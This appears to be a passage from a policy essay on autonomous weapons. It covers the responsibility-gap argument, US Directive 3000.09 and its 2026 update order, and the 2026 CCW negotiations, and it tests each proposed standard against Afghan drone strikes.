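The first campaigners on military robots addressed drones and autonomous weapons together. In 2009 Noel Sharkey, Robert Sparrow and two colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They proposed a ban on armed autonomous machines and limits on the range and weapons of remotely operated ones. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that began work in 2013, took up only the ban.

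Armed drones and autonomous weapons raise different objections. The usual complaints about drone strikes, such as secrecy and weak evidence, concern how people use the aircraft, which a crew can operate lawfully or unlawfully. Critics of autonomous weapons object that no person chooses the target. There was probably also a political motive for treating the two subjects separately, though this is an inference. The United States, Britain and Israel already relied on armed drones and were unlikely to give them up, whereas hardly any army depended on weapons that chose human targets.

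The Pentagon and its critics now distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in much the same way. Human Rights Watch (2023), which criticises the Pentagon's rules, counts remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons. Pakistan may have connected drones and autonomous weapons more closely. In 2013, after nine years of American drone strikes on its territory, it became the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, but the connection between the strikes and that call is inferred.

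Larry Lewis had counted civilian casualties from drones in Afghanistan. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), he used American operations there and in Iraq to argue that people control an attack at many points before anyone fires, and that rules for autonomous weapons should cover the whole process.

The directive's link to Afghanistan is weaker. Scharre, who had served there, led the group that drafted it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive lists human error, failures in the interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications among the possible causes of unintended attacks. Those causes would fit the K-MAX crash and the runaway Reaper, but it is a guess that such accidents influenced the drafters.

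### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued its directive. They called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had them.

They argued mainly that such weapons could not follow the law of war, because telling a civilian from a fighter often requires understanding someone's intentions. They imagined a frightened mother running after her two children, who were playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier might recognise the game, but a machine might detect only one person running towards it and two others with weapons. They doubted that Arkin's ethical governor could solve this. They also argued that machines would lack the compassion that sometimes stops people from killing, and that victims would have nobody to hold responsible.

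The Afghan cases give this argument mixed support. Something like compassion protected the girl with the goats, but the Uruzgan drone crew showed little of it, despite having hours to think. The argument about recognising intentions is also partly a prediction about technology, and AI has improved greatly since 2012.

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, succeeded Philip Alston as the UN's expert on unlawful killings. In his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, he asked every state to suspend the testing, production and use of "lethal autonomous robotics" until there were international rules. He granted that machines would not kill out of panic, revenge or prejudice, and that in some circumstances they might behave better than soldiers.

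But Heyns thought it might be wrong to let a machine decide who dies, however accurate it was. That objection has little bearing on the Afghan drone strikes, in which people deliberated, sometimes for hours, and still killed the wrong people. Heyns did draw one lesson from drones, that states had readily used them outside recognised battlefields and might do the same with autonomous weapons. This concern applies more to Pakistan and Yemen than to Afghanistan.

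### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow had developed the argument about responsibility in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He argued that soldiers can fight a war justly only if someone can be held responsible for the people they kill. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who would be responsible.

The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, they could not have predicted everything it would do. The commander sent it out but did not control its choice, and blaming the commander seems less fair the more autonomous the machine is. Sparrow argued that punishing the machine would be pointless because he assumed it could not suffer. He compared the problem to the use of child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but are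 too young to bear full responsibility.

The usual reply is that commanders answer for the decision to deploy the weapon. An officer who orders an artillery barrage doesn't know exactly where each shell will land, but is responsible for taking the risk. Someone who releases a machine that may misidentify people takes a similar risk. The Pentagon takes this view. A defense official told the news site NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

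This answers Sparrow if the commander knew, or should have known, that the machine was unreliable. It is less convincing if the machine passed its tests and then behaved unexpectedly. Heyns noted that commanders are normally liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a harder example, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the drones might search for them one by one. If the drones then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

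General McKenzie called himself fully responsible for the Kabul strike, but the Pentagon punished no one. The gap Sparrow described is slightly different. People made every important choice in that strike, and investigators could ask them why. If an autonomous weapon had picked out the car, there might have been no person whose misjudgement they could examine.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

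The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, set American policy until a new version replaced it on January 25, 2023. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Both types must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In 2016 the American mission to the UN explained that the right level changes with the circumstances. A commander might therefore exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and kind of target in advance, then let the weapon find the targets itself.

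*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor uses the phrase "human in the loop". The defense official who spoke to NOTUS also said that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe American practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

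The directive's more concrete rules concern design and testing. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. Developers must test it in realistic conditions against an opponent trying to defeat it.

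Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

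The directive exempts four categories from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and vessels with people on board, by attacking objects such as incoming missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by attacking objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

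Officials can also ask for a waiver when there is an urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, the same outlet reports. The Pentagon later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of particular weapons, so it is unknown whether any has needed one since.

The directive excludes some weapons, including mines, unguided bombs and munitions that an operator guides manually, for example with a laser. The laser-guided Hellfires that Predators and Reapers fired in Afghanistan seem to belong to this last group. The directive covers the drone's semi-autonomous functions, but it deals mostly with how machines fail and much less with how a crew, its analysts and a distant commander share information.

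The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, and a working group to help officials through the process. Breaking Defense found no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Lawfare, a website on national security law, also judged the new version similar in substance to the old one, though it welcomed the clarifications. Human Rights Watch called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

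### The update President Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. An opinion article published the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, still treated the update as pending.

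No revision of the 2023 directive appears to have been made public by early December 2026. On November 30, the officials setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together, sent senior leaders a list of deadlines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) does not mention a revised directive among the milestones it reports from that list. The Pentagon may have missed its deadline for the revision or kept the new text internal.

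Other American policies did change in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Hegseth required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon took what Liang (2026) calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

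The Senate Armed Services Committee responded in June with a draft law that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review legal requirements, so a defense secretary alone could no longer drop them. Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon. The military would have to record how the weapon selected targets and keep a central collection of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves far more to the Pentagon's discretion. Liang also notes that the Pentagon's testing office, which the Senate draft relies on, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

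The United States has not said publicly whether it uses offensive weapons with full autonomy. Just Security found no reports that it does. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia began using the V2U in February 2025, an attack drone that can reportedly find, select and hit targets without an operator.

### From the first meeting to a deadline

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular types of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

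Members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts held the first informal meeting in May 2014. Members set up a formal group of government experts in 2016. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. At the 2021 review conference, members could not agree to start treaty negotiations. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by 2026, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be.

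UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. The group adopted a report in September 2026, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as heavily watered down.

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol due in 2027. On October 23, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed giving negotiators an extra year, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and 15 more in 2028. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). However, a majority at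 the UN can pass a resolution even if a few countries object.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday, November 16, 2026, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations continued informally. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold's account describes how the text changed in the closed meetings.

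| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| October 23 | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, November 19 | "Negotiate", or perhaps "consider and formulate", a protocol, or perhaps an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
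| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. But the Associated Press reported the same outcome in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News.

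Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

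Supporters of a treaty gave way in the final hours because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had settled for talking about the weapons for a fourteenth year. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

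The new mandate is a small step forward because it calls for an instrument rather than only elements of one. But states have not agreed on what the instrument should prohibit or whether it should bind them, and Russia or the United States can block either decision in 2028.

Løvold argues that supporters should now work outside the convention. States did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything the CCW would produce, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

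### Would these standards have stopped an Afghan strike?

Most of the proposed standards concern whether a person controls the weapon. In the Afghan cases a person did, but often relied on someone else's interpretation of the video. In Uruzgan, the commander who approved the attack could not see the drone's video. In Kabul, the strike cell watched drone video for eight hours and misinterpreted it.

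Many campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which has several definitions. Article 36, the campaign group that did most to popularise it, proposed in 2016 that it require predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the target and its surroundings, enough time for human judgement and intervention, and someone who is accountable.

| Standard | Uruzgan, 2010 | Kabul, 2021 |
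|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Met | Met |
| Appropriate human judgment (United States) | Arguably met, because the term is undefined | Arguably met |
| Supervision, a way to stop the attack, and records (Senate draft) | Mostly met, but with gaps in the records | Probably met |
| Meaningful human control (Article 36) | Not met, because the commander lacked accurate information | Doubtful, because the strike cell had two minutes to study the courtyard |
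| Ban on autonomous weapons | Does not apply | Does not apply |

These are judgements about how each standard might apply, since nobody wrote the standards for strikes like these. The Australian Army website The Cove lists Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" alongside the American phrase. Both would raise the same difficulty as "appropriate" human judgment, because an officer could have said before either strike that the level of oversight was appropriate.

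The Senate's requirement for records would have been more useful after the attack. McHale's investigators had incomplete transcripts, so they could not determine whether the ground force commander had told Kandahar that he was about to attack. They might have been able to with better records, but the commander still would not have known who was in the vehicles.

Article 36's standard is the only one of these that the Uruzgan strike clearly fails. That failure could have been recognised beforehand, because the commander knew he had no video receiver and someone could have asked what the screeners were reporting. The Sangin strike fails the standard for a similar reason, since the analyst's doubts never reached the officers who authorised the missile. The standard's requirement for accurate information is harder to apply to the Kabul strike, because the strike cell had its own pictures and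 mistakenly thought its information was accurate.

Software may increasingly do the screeners' work. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped organise 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many people were presumably working at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a target.

If a program labels the people in a drone's video and a commander approves each shot after reading the labels, the directive would probably classify the system as semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review, even if the commander never saw the video. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the chain of software that reads sensors and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. Officials would then have to examine how often the program mistakes a farmer for a fighter. They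 would also have to examine what happens to its warnings, because the drone crew in Uruzgan did not pass on the screeners' observation that the convoy was leaving.
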